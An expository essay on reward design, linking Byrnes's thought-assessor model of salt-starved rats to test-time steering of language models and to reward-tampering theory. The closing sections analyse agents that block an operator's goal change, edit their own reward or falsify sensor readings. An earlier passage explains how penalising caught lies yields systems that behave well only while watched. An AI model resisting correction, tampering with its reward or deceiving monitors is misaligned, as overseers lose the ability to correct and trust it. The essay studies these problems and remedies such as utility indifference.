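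Byrnes (2020), in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, first drew this lesson from the experiment. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal its designers intended. Byrnes was struck that the rats seemed to have acquired the goal of eating salt when deprived of it before they had ever been deprived. He compared the assessors to an automatic interpretability tool, a tool for identifying what a network's internal activity represents. He said he did not know whether AI designers should adopt the idea.

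*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* considers three ways the evaluator might detect that the rest of the brain is imagining salt. First, the cortex might output its prediction of each sensory signal, but Byrnes knew of no independent evidence for this. Second, the brain might reward the cortex for signalling "salt" whenever the rat tasted it. He thought this scheme was flawed because the cortex could learn to send the signal throughout a salt shortage to get the reward, whether or not it was thinking about salt. He preferred the third option, a separate module that learns from the taste buds to recognise thoughts of salt, and this became the thought assessor.

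### What the commenters changed

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the salt result was as hard for existing methods as Byrnes had claimed. He suggested that an agent could learn that the lever leads to salt, and a planner could then calculate that salt is good in a shortage. Byrnes replied that this works only if the planner can apply the true reward function to imagined situations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can do this because it has the rules for winning. Its successor MuZero must learn to predict reward from past rewards, so it would have no basis for predicting that salt would become good.

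Gleave said that most planning methods he had seen do assume access to the reward function, and Byrnes amended the essay to allow for them. For artificial agents, Gleave's point seems right. A planner with a fixed cost, like the one LeCun proposes, can revalue salt without any thought assessors if its world model predicts the variables in the cost. Byrnes's design is more useful when those variables are hard to find in the learned model, or when the evaluator is too complicated to run on imagined situations. He thinks the second is true of the brain, where reward depends on hormones, pain receptors and the activity of millions of neurons.

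Two other commenters asked why a rat rewarded for thinking about salt wouldn't just sit and think about it. Byrnes conceded the point and proposed that the reward follows changes in the expectation of salt. For example, if a rise in expectation from 0 to 1 brings a reward of 2, the fall back to 0 when the rat stops expecting salt brings −2, so a daydream earns nothing overall. If the rat eats the salt, the reward from eating replaces the loss.

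In 2022, Byrnes posted a list of corrections. He had divided the brain into the neocortex and everything beneath it, but he now assigned most of the lower structures to the learning subsystem. He also placed the salt assessor in a circuit that includes the insula, a region involved in taste, instead of in the amygdala. He no longer thought that changes in expectation explained this experiment, though he kept that explanation for other cases.

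The most important correction for AI occurs when one subsystem fools the other. People can't salivate at will, but they can make their mouths water a little by vividly imagining a salty cracker. Each time they do this without eating one, the assessor gets a correction that makes it harder to fool. Byrnes compares this to adversarial training in machine learning, where one network learns to fool another while the other learns not to be fooled. He concedes that the part that produces thoughts might end up consistently in control.

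A separate assessor therefore doesn't completely solve the problem of false signals. If a robot's planner is rewarded whenever the assessor predicts that the battery will be charged, training will favour thoughts that produce that prediction, including misleading ones. Frequently checking the predictions against the real battery would help, but the check would come too late if a plan did serious harm the first time.

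Byrnes replaced the essay in June 2024 and now says the original has "some kernels of truth" but many mistakes. The replacement deals with the sugar-water result, which seems to contradict the simple lesson he had drawn from the salt rats. Dickinson read an early draft with a different thesis and, by Byrnes's account, criticised it devastatingly. Byrnes has kept the central claim that an innate rule responds to learned predictions, but he has several times changed his account of where in the brain this happens and how far ahead it works.

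### What evolution supplied

Byrnes also uses the assessors to answer a problem that Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, raised in his 2022 essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Turner argued that the genome can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear, because a learned concept such as death has no predictable location in the brain. He concluded that the fear must arise less directly.

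Byrnes starts from the same difficulty. He describes the learned world model as a huge collection of unlabelled patterns, in which the concept of a particular food might be "thing #6564457". In his model, the genome only has to supply a taste receptor and a process that learns which patterns come before the taste, so it doesn't have to find the food's pattern itself. This avoids Turner's problem for salt, but it depends on having a receptor that detects salt. Sexual attraction has no single receptor, so Byrnes suggests that innate detectors of certain sights, sounds, smells and touches supply an approximate signal. It is hard to say what the signal for death would be.

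Byrnes's later essay *Reward Function Design* explains how an assessor could extend a simple innate detector. Suppose the brain has a circuit that detects a large spider in view. The circuit can't detect a spider that is out of sight but still dangerous. If the brain punished only the sight of spiders, an animal could learn to feel better by closing its eyes. An assessor that takes thoughts as input can generalise from the thought of a visible spider to the thought of a hidden one, because the two have a lot in common, and the steering subsystem can then treat both as bad.

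Byrnes calls this generalisation upstream of the reward, because it happens before the brain computes the reward. It would let a rule about the taste of salt apply to the sight of a lever. But the assessor is still learning, and might eventually distinguish hidden spiders from visible ones. In the discussion of his 2020 essay, Byrnes expected that people who repeatedly imagined food without eating would stop salivating after some weeks. The rule will keep applying to new cases like these only if something limits this learning.

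The genome also had to supply the rule that salt is good in a shortage. When one commenter asked whether rats might learn this, Byrnes answered that it was probably innate, because learning it by trial and error would often be fatal. Although the need may have been new to the rats in the experiment, many of their ancestors must have run short of sodium. Natural selection favoured animals that responded well, so in a broad sense it had trained the rats' brains for the test.

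The salt result therefore shows only that an individual can pass the highest grade of the revaluation test if an earlier process has already solved the problem. It gives no reason to expect an animal to respond correctly to a deficiency that none of its ancestors faced. In an artificial agent, the designers take evolution's place, so they have to anticipate the need.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same history. Byrnes had written that the genome was "trying" to give the rat the goal of eating salt, and had succeeded. Yudkowsky objected that evolution selected only for reproductive success and produced animals with no concept of it. Instead, they have a mass of complicated internal machinery that produces, among other things, an attraction to salt during a shortage. He thought this attraction looks like a simple goal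 to people because they share much of the machinery. He considered the result a failure as an example of a designer getting what it selected for.

Yudkowsky was comparing AI training to evolution, which found the whole brain by blind search. Byrnes replied that he was comparing programmers to the genome, because he expects them to write the learning algorithm themselves and then write a steering subsystem for it. He acknowledged that the simplest version, which just rewards the system for doing what the programmers want, would not be reliable.

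Yudkowsky accepts that the rats valued a state they had never experienced, so the objection does not refute the claim that a built-in rule can redirect a learning system. It does count against assuming that designers can write a rule for whatever they want. Another commenter observed that evolution gave animals specific goals, such as keeping their salt in balance, but did not make them want reproductive success as such, even though wanting it would probably have helped. An assessor can learn from salt's distinctive taste, whereas reproductive success is an abstract result of a whole life and provides nothing comparable to learn from.

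### Reward function design

The goals designers most want an AI system to have may be closer to reproductive success than to salt. Byrnes hopes that human social instincts can show how to give an AI system such goals. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, the outline of his revised introduction, attributes all human desires, including compassion and a wish for justice, directly or indirectly to the brain's innate reward function. Under his plan, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes it, researchers would learn how the drives behind human social and moral intuitions work, edit those drives, and install them in an AI system.

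The two-subsystem model has attracted some interest outside alignment research. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine, praises it as a "remarkable synthesis" of the neuroscience literature. The engineering proposal is much less developed. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be. Yet a small change to the reward function can reverse what a system learns. AlphaZero would become superhuman at losing if it received −1 for winning and +1 for losing.

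His main example of a difficult reward is a penalty for lying. The penalty applies only when somebody detects the lie, so it in effect punishes getting caught. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. He argues that such functions will eventually produce systems that behave well only while someone is watching. An evaluator that received predictions from thought assessors could respond to the intention to deceive before the system acted on it. The salt rats are a simple precedent because, on his account, their steering subsystem responded to an expectation of salt when there was no salt to taste.

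Even a good rule might not control the system's choices. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* points out that an agent that plans ahead generally pursues what its learned values favour, rather than trying to maximise its reward signal. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their innate reward function would rate the drug as good, but their learned value function rates it as bad, and they act on the learned value. In the formula above, this happens when s is small. If a designer changed the built-in rule, the system might keep following its old values in any plan whose outcome the assessors did not strongly predict.

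Some readers doubt that better reward functions can do as much as Byrnes hopes. One commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argued that a capable system that strongly optimises any single number will tend towards extreme solutions, so designers also need other tools, such as limits on the system's environment. A reply in the discussion of *Reward Function Design* argues that if designers could write the motivation they want perfectly in code, they could put it directly into the planner and wouldn't need a reward function. A reward function with thought assessors is therefore most useful for things that designers can recognise in examples but can't define.

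Deception seems to be one of those things, but examples of it are hard to obtain. A list of unsolved problems in the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* begins with identifying which variables in an unlabelled world model, if any, correspond to a human or to human values. An assessor could in principle find the variables for deception by learning from labelled cases. Suppose a system tells ten lies and its overseers catch four. If the assessor trains on all ten, with the other six labelled as honest, it will learn to recognise lies that are likely to be caught, which is the fault Byrnes wanted to avoid. If it trains only on the four caught lies and on statements known to be honest, it may learn to recognise the intention to deceive, but recognising carelessness could fit those examples equally well. The rat's salt assessor did not have this problem, because the tongue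 detected every squirt.

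## Language models whose objectives are set at the time of use

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a list of probabilities. Developers who can't define a quality such as harmlessness can still train a network to score examples of it, and they routinely do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores. If they have several reward models, they usually add up the scores with fixed weights. This trains the language model to make one compromise between, say, helpfulness and harmlessness, and anyone who wants a different compromise has to train it again.

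Researchers have found several ways to set the weights on a language model's objectives at the time of use. The user's weights can be included in the prompt or used to blend stored parameters. A separate value model can reweight candidate text during generation, or an engineer can shift the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.

### Weights that the model has learned to follow

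Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained a language model to write answers that match reward scores given in the prompt. They scored every answer in their training data with each reward model, put those scores into the prompt, and trained the language model to reproduce the answer. A humorous but unhelpful answer might have a score of 1.4 for humour and −0.8 for helpfulness. Low-scoring answers were useful too, because the model learned from them what low-scoring text looks like.

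Few answers in the data scored well on everything, so in a second stage the model wrote 20,000 answers to prompts that asked for very high scores. The researchers discarded any answer that fell below a threshold on every reward and trained the model on the rest.

The user gives each objective a weight, and a formula turns the weights into target scores. With two objectives, a weight of at least 0.5 sets the target to the highest score found in training, and a smaller weight sets it proportionally lower. If scores run from −2 to 3, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become targets of 3 and 1. A simpler formula, which uses each weight as the fraction of the way from the lowest score to the highest, would set targets of 1.5 and −0.5, less than the model can achieve on both objectives. Yang and colleagues found that it gave worse results.

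In experiments with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, a single model trained with this method achieved better trade-offs than five models trained separately, each for a different set of weights. The single model took between 54 and 153 hours of processor time, compared with 1,477 hours for the five models. Rewarded soups, which trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters according to the user's weights, took 623 hours.

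Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, found that a model that received its weights only through the prompt produced a rather narrow range of compromises. Their own method, like rewarded soups, blends parameters:

θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ

Here θᵢ is a copy of some of the model's parameters for objective i, and wᵢ is the user's weight on that objective. In each round of training, the algorithm picks random weights, blends the copies, and has the blended model write a summary. It scores the summary with the same weights and adjusts the copies. This trains the copies to work well in combination, whereas rewarded soups trains them separately and relies on their average performing well.

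Wang and colleagues tested this mainly on models with 220 million parameters that summarised news articles. Blending gave better trade-offs than rewarded soups and a wider range of compromises than using the prompt alone. Copying only the attention layers, which control how the model relates one part of a text to another, worked nearly as well as copying everything. Rewarded soups did better when all the weight was on one objective, because the user gets a model trained for that objective alone.

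The blended parameters change whenever the blending weights do, but this is not retraining, because the learned copies stay fixed. The system computes the blend from them once, before it starts generating text.

Both methods can handle new mixtures of objectives, which is the middle grade of the revaluation test. Neither can handle an objective that no reward model scored during training, for much the same reason that a network that takes a bodily state as input can't handle a need that was absent from its training. *Rewards-in-Context* would have no prompt marker for the new objective, and *Conditional Language Policy* would have no copy for it.

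*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) later adapted these mechanisms so that users can also set how sensitive a single model is to risk. Users can't set this with weights on average scores. If one style of answer always scores 5 and another scores 0 or 10 equally often, both average 5, but a cautious user would prefer the first.

### Scoring text while the model writes it

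Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, leave the language model unchanged and train a second network as a value function. It reads an unfinished answer and predicts how well the finished answer will score. The system then chooses the next piece of text y with probability

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)·exp(V(y)/b)

Here p₀(y) is the language model's probability for y, and V(y) is the predicted score if the answer continues with y. The sign ∝ means the system divides the results by their total so they add up to 1. A small b gives the value function more influence, and a large b keeps the text closer to what the language model would have written on its own. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off at each token between raising the predicted score and staying close to the original model.

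Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and b is 0.5. If the second answer has a value of 1 and the first 0, the rule multiplies 0.4 by exp(2), or about 7.39, to get 2.96. Dividing by the total of 3.56 gives the second answer a probability of about 0.83. If the values are swapped, the first answer's probability becomes about 0.92. The preference reverses immediately, without any change to the language model's parameters.

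An answer that the language model considers very unlikely gains much less. With a base probability of 0.001 and a value of 1, it reaches only about 0.7%. At this setting the evaluator mostly chooses among answers that the model already proposes. A smaller b can make even a rare answer likely:

| b | Answer with a base probability of 0.4 | Answer with a base probability of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.3% |
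| 0.5 | 83% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 13% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% |

But a small b also magnifies the value function's mistakes. If its score for an answer is 0.3 too high, the answer's odds rise by a factor of 1.8 when b is 0.5 and 20 when b is 0.1. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons to modest departures from the original model because larger ones showed clear signs of overfitting.

They also tried a coarser method, in which the language model writes several versions of the next block of text and the system keeps the one with the highest value. This method can only choose among the versions the model writes. A continuation with a probability of 0.001 appears in about 0.6% of batches of 6 and 5% of batches of 50.

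In a test where longer answers scored higher, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as writing 50 complete answers and keeping the longest. Results were weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness. Scoring single tokens made little difference, and scoring blocks helped substantially but less than choosing among complete answers. The value function was inaccurate here, giving the higher score to the answer people preferred in 63% of pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train it.

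One of their experiments is a fairly close parallel to the salt result. When the system favoured helpful and harmless answers, the answers also became longer. The researchers then added the value function for length with a negative weight. The answers returned to about their original length but became somewhat less helpful and harmless. A forecast of length, like the salt forecast in Reward Bases, can therefore be used for opposite preferences. The value functions also worked with larger language models that they had not been trained on.

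### What the value function assumes

The value function predicts the score an answer will get if the original language model writes the rest of it. The thirsty agent at the junction had the same problem, because its forecasts reflected its old habits.

Suppose an answer can begin with either of two equally likely openings, A and B. After A, the original model writes an excellent answer, worth 1, 10% of the time and a useless one, worth 0, 90% of the time. After B, the answer is always worth 0.5. The value function assigns 0.1 to A and 0.5 to B, so with b at 0.2 the system chooses B about 88% of the time. But the system would also control what came after A. If it chose between the two endings by the same rule, it would write the excellent one 94% of the time.

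*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods that spend extra computation on each answer, likewise defines the value of an unfinished answer relative to the policy that will complete it. It warns that learned value models generally can't rule out that a discarded unfinished answer would have led to a good result. For an agent with a new need, that discarded answer could be the only route to what it lacks.

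### Combining specialists

A system can also steer text without a value model. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start with one language model trained for each objective and multiply their probabilities, using the user's weights as exponents:

p(y) ∝ p₁(y)^w₁ · p₂(y)^w₂ · …

This works because, in the ideal case, the usual kind of training on reward Rᵢ produces a model whose probabilities are proportional to p₀(y)·exp(Rᵢ(y)/b). Multiplying the models' probabilities therefore adds their rewards.

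Three answers can replace the three places in the earlier example of the hungry and thirsty agent. A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for humour, B scores 0 and 3, and C scores 2 on both. The answers are equally likely under the original model, and b is 1.

| Answer | Model trained for helpfulness | Model trained for humour | Using each model half the time | Multiplying with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
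| A | 71% | 4% | 37% | 27% |
| B | 4% | 71% | 37% | 27% |
| C | 26% | 26% | 26% | 45% |

Neither specialist ranks C highest, and switching between them doesn't change that. Multiplying their probabilities puts C first, so the combined system can produce a compromise that no single model was trained to produce.

With three objectives weighted equally, Shi and colleagues' method scored 12.8% higher than averaging the models' parameters. When balancing harmlessness against humour, it did worse than a model trained for that mixture. In another test, combining three models with the best weights reduced toxic output almost to zero and improved three other measures, including coding and mathematics, by 7.9% to 33.3%. The method also accepts some negative weights, so it can turn an objective into something to avoid. Its main drawbacks are that it has to run every specialist model at once and that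 all of them must divide text into the same tokens.

Users may not know which weights they want. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method, RMOD, that recalculates the weights for each block of text to protect whichever objective is doing worst. In tests with up to ten objectives drawn from common values, rights and duties, RMOD's worst score was consistently better than that of equal weighting, but both methods got worse as the number of objectives grew. Recalculating the weights added less than 4.5% to the time per token.

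That rule is closer to a need signal than weights typed in by a user, because the system computes it from the current text. An engineer could do the same with a robot's sensors, for example by raising the weight on short answers as the battery runs down.

### Shifting the model's internal state

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, act inside the network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that they rely on a regularity in language models, in which a personality trait corresponds to a direction in the space of internal activations. To find the direction, researchers start from a description of the trait in ordinary language and collect the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. They average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector v. While the model is writing, they add a multiple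 of it to the activations h:

h becomes h + αv

Suppose two of the model's activations average 3 and 1 when it flatters the user, and 1 and 1 when it doesn't. The vector is the difference, (2, 0). With α at −0.5, activations of 3 and 4 become 2 and 4, which should make the model less flattering. A positive α would strengthen the trait.

The researchers compute v in advance and set α by hand, so α works like a weight in Reward Bases. The method might still look like retraining, because adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as changing one set of the network's built-in constants. According to the textbook, engineers can use a negative α to correct traits that training introduced by accident. The textbook also describes work that combined ten vectors, two for each of the five main dimensions in a common model of human personality.

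Engineers can also use a persona vector to monitor a model, by measuring how far its activations lie in the direction of the trait. The measurement could serve as one of Byrnes's thought assessors, with a fixed rule responding to it before the model finishes its answer. But the measurement has no equivalent of the signal from the tongue that checks the salt assessor, so its accuracy is limited by the examples used to produce the vector.

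Steering with a persona vector doesn't revalue an outcome, though, because it applies the same shift to everything the model writes, whatever the model predicts will follow. A salt shortage made the salt lever attractive without changing the appeal of the third lever. A recklessness vector might make a robot readier to approach the salt lever, but it could equally make the robot readier to approach a lever that gives a shock.

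### Several needs over a hundred steps

All these methods set an objective and then judge single answers or summaries. An agent with needs has to meet them over many steps and stop when it has had enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can do this when the objectives are written in the prompt.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each performed four purely numerical tasks with no spatial layout. At each step, the model received the rules, the current levels, the rewards for its last action and the full history. It then specified how much to consume as one or two whole numbers. Each trial lasted 100 steps, and each model had 10 trials per task.

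In the simplest task, the model had to keep one level near a target. The level changed at random, falling by about 1 unit per step on average, and the model could raise it by consuming units but could not lower it. Each unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level was more than 10 units above or below the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of that distance. The best policy is therefore to consume about 1 unit per step on average, and nothing when the level is high. Both models mostly did this.

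The second task had two such levels, independent of each other, and both models often failed at it. In one trial, GPT-4o mini controlled both levels well for about 40 steps and then began to consume too much of the second resource. It finished 227 units above the target for that resource, while keeping the first level within its band. In another trial, it increased its consumption of the second resource slightly at almost every step. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at once and was 10,984 units above the target, so it earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for excess.

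In the third task, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals. Each total brought smaller rewards as it grew, and there was a penalty for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with totals of 110 and 120, gave everything to the first from step 11 onward, and ended with 1,076 and 154. On the last step, its 10 units earned about 0.9 points. Giving them to the second total would have earned 6.3 points and reduced the penalty, which had reached 460. A hint in the prompt about the need for balance improved results, but some trials still failed in this way.

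The last task was to harvest a resource that regrew. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 but then often rotated between taking 2, 3 and 4 units, although the growth rule would have let it take 5 every time without reducing the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose stress that the models seemed to understand the tasks, since they often did well at first and their failures followed patterns. They suggest several causes for the failures. A model may copy its own recent actions from the history instead of responding to the current levels. It may default to treating more reward as always better. It may also have learned to put everything into one objective because it was trained on weighted sums of rewards. A fixed weighted sum favours this extreme. For example, if two goods have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the model can distribute 10 units, giving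 all 10 to the first scores 6, while an even split scores 5.

The copying explanation would be easy to test. Because the tasks don't require the history, an experimenter could show the model only the rules and the present levels, and see whether the runaway consumption disappeared. But copying alone doesn't explain why the problem arises only when there are several objectives, and *BioBlue* doesn't answer that question.

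The study doesn't establish how common these failures are, because the researchers looked for patterns by hand, published selected extracts and reported no overall scores. Some trials succeeded from beginning to end. There seems to be no published replication. Both models date from 2024, and more capable ones might do much better on tasks this simple. The results show that a model can receive accurate need signals and correct rewards at every step and still stop acting on them.

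### Changed wants or changed outputs?

All these methods can be read as changing only what a language model writes. In controlled decoding, the language model computes the same probabilities as before, and another program overrides some of its choices. *Rewards-in-Context* trains by imitation, so its model has learned which text goes with a high humour score without learning to seek humour. A request for a score of 3 may be more like a style instruction than like hunger.

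The system can also be considered as a whole. A rat's innate evaluator may be separate from the part of its brain that predicts salt, but nobody concludes from this that the rat doesn't want the salt. In controlled decoding, the value function predicts the reward for the finished answer and so favours tokens that earn nothing themselves, much as an agent values a corridor that leads to food. *Conditional Language Policy* and persona vectors also change the computation inside the language model, not just the choice among its outputs.

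Being able to restore the original behaviour by removing the value function doesn't settle the matter, because the rats also lost much of their interest in the lever when their sodium returned to normal.

A better test is how far ahead a change in the objective affects the assistant's choices. Putting more weight on short answers would make an assistant's answers shorter whether it changed what the assistant wants or only its outputs. An assistant that wanted to keep the conversation short might also ask a question now to avoid a long explanation three messages later. Mudgal and colleagues' value function forecasts only to the end of the current answer, so it would not favour that question for avoiding the later explanation. For controlled decoding as they tested it, "changed outputs" therefore seems the better description, or at most a want that extends to the end of one answer.

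The evidence on the other methods is less clear. Wang and colleagues measured summary quality, which can't distinguish a model that pursues accuracy from one that has learned an accurate style. Persona vectors affect a trait in many contexts, which is more like a change of character than a change of wording, but a model can show a trait such as flattery in every sentence without planning for it. *BioBlue* involves long sequences of actions. Its models often acted for dozens of steps as if to keep both levels near their targets, then kept consuming one resource despite severe consequences. But it tested only objectives written in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether blended parameters or a persona vector would work better over long sequences.

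An experimenter could find out by combining the two kinds of study. The model would have to manage the levels of two resources over 100 steps, and halfway through the experimenter would change the weights, the value function or the activations to make one resource more important. The model would have to give up some of that resource now to get more of it later. A model whose outputs alone had changed would probably start asking for more of the resource. If the model instead accepted the early loss and kept to the plan, that would be much better evidence that the intervention had changed what it was pursuing.

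## Agents that can influence what they will want

The rats in the salt experiment could neither foresee nor avoid the injections that changed their needs. An artificial agent that plans ahead may be able to do both. It might predict that an operator is about to change its weights and try to stop the change, or discover that covering its battery gauge stops it from wanting to recharge. Whether it has a reason to interfere depends especially on whether it scores its plans by the wants it has now or the wants it will have later.

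### Weights within the agent's reach

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

r = m₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + m₂ × (rocks in the goal area)

The weights work like those in Reward Bases, except that the agent can change them. Two squares on the grid each flip one weight between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on them. The user stands on another square and wants only diamonds. If the agent passes, the user corrects the weights to 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent starts with the wrong weights, which reward rocks. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does best by setting both weights to 1 and collecting everything.

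Everitt and colleagues analyse such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first can affect the second. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. In the grid, a chain leads from the agent's action to its next weights and on to its later rewards, so the designer's task is to break that chain.

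### Three agents and a switch

Suppose an agent wants diamonds, and its operator is about to make it want rocks instead. Ten steps remain, and at each the agent can collect one diamond or one rock. Blocking the switch would take one step. The names in the table come from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016).

| Agent | How it scores a plan | Score if it allows the switch | Score if it blocks the switch |
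|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | By present wants, assuming they will also guide its later actions | 10 | 9 |
| Realistic | By present wants, while predicting that new wants will guide its later actions | 0 | 9 |
| Hedonistic | By the wants it will have at each later step | 10 | 9 |

The ignorant agent expects to collect ten diamonds after the switch, so it sees no reason to give anything up to block it. It will actually collect ten rocks, and its mistake lets the operator change what it wants. The realistic agent correctly predicts that it would collect no diamonds after the switch, so it blocks the switch.

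The hedonistic agent allows the switch because ten rocks will be worth as much to it after the switch as ten diamonds are now. But it would also gain by making its wants easier to satisfy. If it could use one step to change its weights so that every item counted double, it would score 18 in the remaining nine steps. The 2016 paper describes a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and sends a command that makes every outcome worth the maximum. The program then has no reason to play good chess, though it may have a reason to stop anyone from reversing the change.

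In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the realistic agent walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. The ignorant agent lets the user correct it and then collects diamonds, as intended. These are mathematical results about ideal agents, not trained ones. They assume that the weights affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on the agent's weights.

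Economists have long studied the same problem in people. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï, 2026) distinguishes a naive agent, which keeps replanning as if it would never revise its plan again, from a sophisticated one, which looks for a plan that its later selves will have no reason to abandon. The ignorant agent is naive in this sense, and the realistic agent is sophisticated. *Variance strikes back* (2025) traces the idea to Strotz, who advised people to choose "the best plan among those that (they) will actually follow". This is good advice for someone trying to save money, but an agent with a mistaken goal is safer if it ignores this advice.

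In 2016, Everitt and colleagues considered realistic agents the safest because an ignorant agent might damage its own goals by accident, though they acknowledged that a realistic agent would resist correction. The later paper treats the choice as a trade-off between protecting the reward function from accidents and letting the user change it. Byrnes's proposal that designers could redirect a system by changing its built-in rule depends on the system letting them.

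A designer may make this choice without realising it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce ignorant agents, because it learns the value of the best later actions under the present reward. Some versions of SARSA, a similar method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes later, may produce realistic ones.

### Filling a bottle before the thirst comes

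The ignorant agent fails to prepare for needs it does not yet have. Suppose a hungry agent beside a stream can gather one unit of food, worth 1, at each of ten steps. After five steps it will also become thirsty, and one drink will then be worth 8, but going back to the stream for it would take all five remaining steps. At the start, the agent can spend one step either filling a bottle, from which it could later drink in one step, or disabling its thirst sensor. The table gives the score each agent expects.

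| Agent | Do nothing | Fill the bottle | Disable the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Realistic | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Hedonistic | 13 | 16 | 9 |

The ignorant agent does nothing, because it scores everything by its present hunger and assumes it will go on gathering food. The realistic agent also cares only about food, but it predicts that thirst will interrupt the gathering, so it disables the sensor. If disabling the sensor took three steps instead of one, it would fill the bottle, but only so that it would stay near the food when thirsty. The hedonistic agent fills the bottle because it values the drink as much as it will when thirsty.

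These scores assume that thirst changes only what the agent wants. If dehydration would also slow it down, even the ignorant agent might fill the bottle to gather more food. Bodily needs often have physical effects like this, which breaks the assumption that wants affect the world only through the agent's actions. A robot that wants only diamonds will recharge if it predicts that a flat battery would stop it collecting them, but it would not provide for a need that had no effect on collecting diamonds.

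The hedonistic agent plans sensibly here, but its scoring can also reward it for letting a need grow. If the value of a drink is proportional to thirst, waiting for thirst to rise from 2 to 8 makes the same drink worth four times as much. Keramati and Gutkin's rule rewards a fall in drive and counts a rise as a loss, which removes this gain.

A planner that rates its predicted water level by a fixed rule, as the cleaning robot rated its battery, would also fill the bottle before it was thirsty. When this agent becomes thirsty, the state of the world changes but its goal stays the same.

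### When the reading is false

An agent with a fixed rule has no reason to alter the rule to escape thirst, but it may have a reason to falsify the reading the rule uses. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of their grid, in which the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area, so it does best by filling its view with fakes and going to that area. A robot with a built-in penalty for low battery could similarly make its gauge always read full.

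One remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on the raw sensor reading. A robot that had tampered with its gauge would still predict that its motors were about to stop, so its internal estimate of the charge would stay low and the penalty for low charge would stay high.

This works only if the evaluator can interpret the agent's beliefs. One version of a world model might represent 90% confidence that the battery is full as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed rule written for the first version would reward the opposite behaviour after retraining, even though nothing outside the agent had changed. The agent may have a reason to protect its old world model from retraining unless, like the ignorant agent, it assumes when planning that its present model will stay in use.

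### Compensation for a change of goal

Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called utility indifference in 2010. The idea is to compensate the agent for a change of goal so exactly that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define a correction that the agent receives just after its reward changes from R to R′:

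C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could still have earned under the old reward, and V(R′) is what it can expect to earn under the new one. Suppose rocks are easier to find, so that the agent could collect ten diamonds or twenty rocks in the time left. Without a correction, an agent that scores by its future wants would favor the switch and might try to cause it. The correction is 10 − 20 = −10, which brings the total after the switch down to 10, the same as for diamonds. Blocking the switch would still use up a step, so the agent doesn't interfere. Once it has received the correction, it can't change it, so it collects as many rocks as possible.

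Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses 1 point if it asks for identification, or if a human check, made 1% of the time, finds a mistake. It can earn 1 point for each drink. Judging age by appearance, which is right two-thirds of the time, earns an average of about 0.50 points per person, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99. The robot therefore gives wristbands to teenagers to increase its later sales. A correction between the two jobs cancels the points from the extra sales, so the robot goes back to giving wristbands only to people who look old enough.

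But the correction also cancels any benefit from preparing for the new goal. Suppose the agent has one more step before its goal switches from diamonds to rocks, and it could use that step to build a cart that doubles its haul of rocks. With the cart, it would collect 36 rocks in the last nine steps instead of 18, but the correction would change from −9 to −27. Those nine steps are worth 9 either way, so the agent would gain nothing from the cart and lose the diamond it could have collected while building it. For the same reason, if thirst changed the agent's reward, an agent with this correction would not fill a bottle before getting thirsty.

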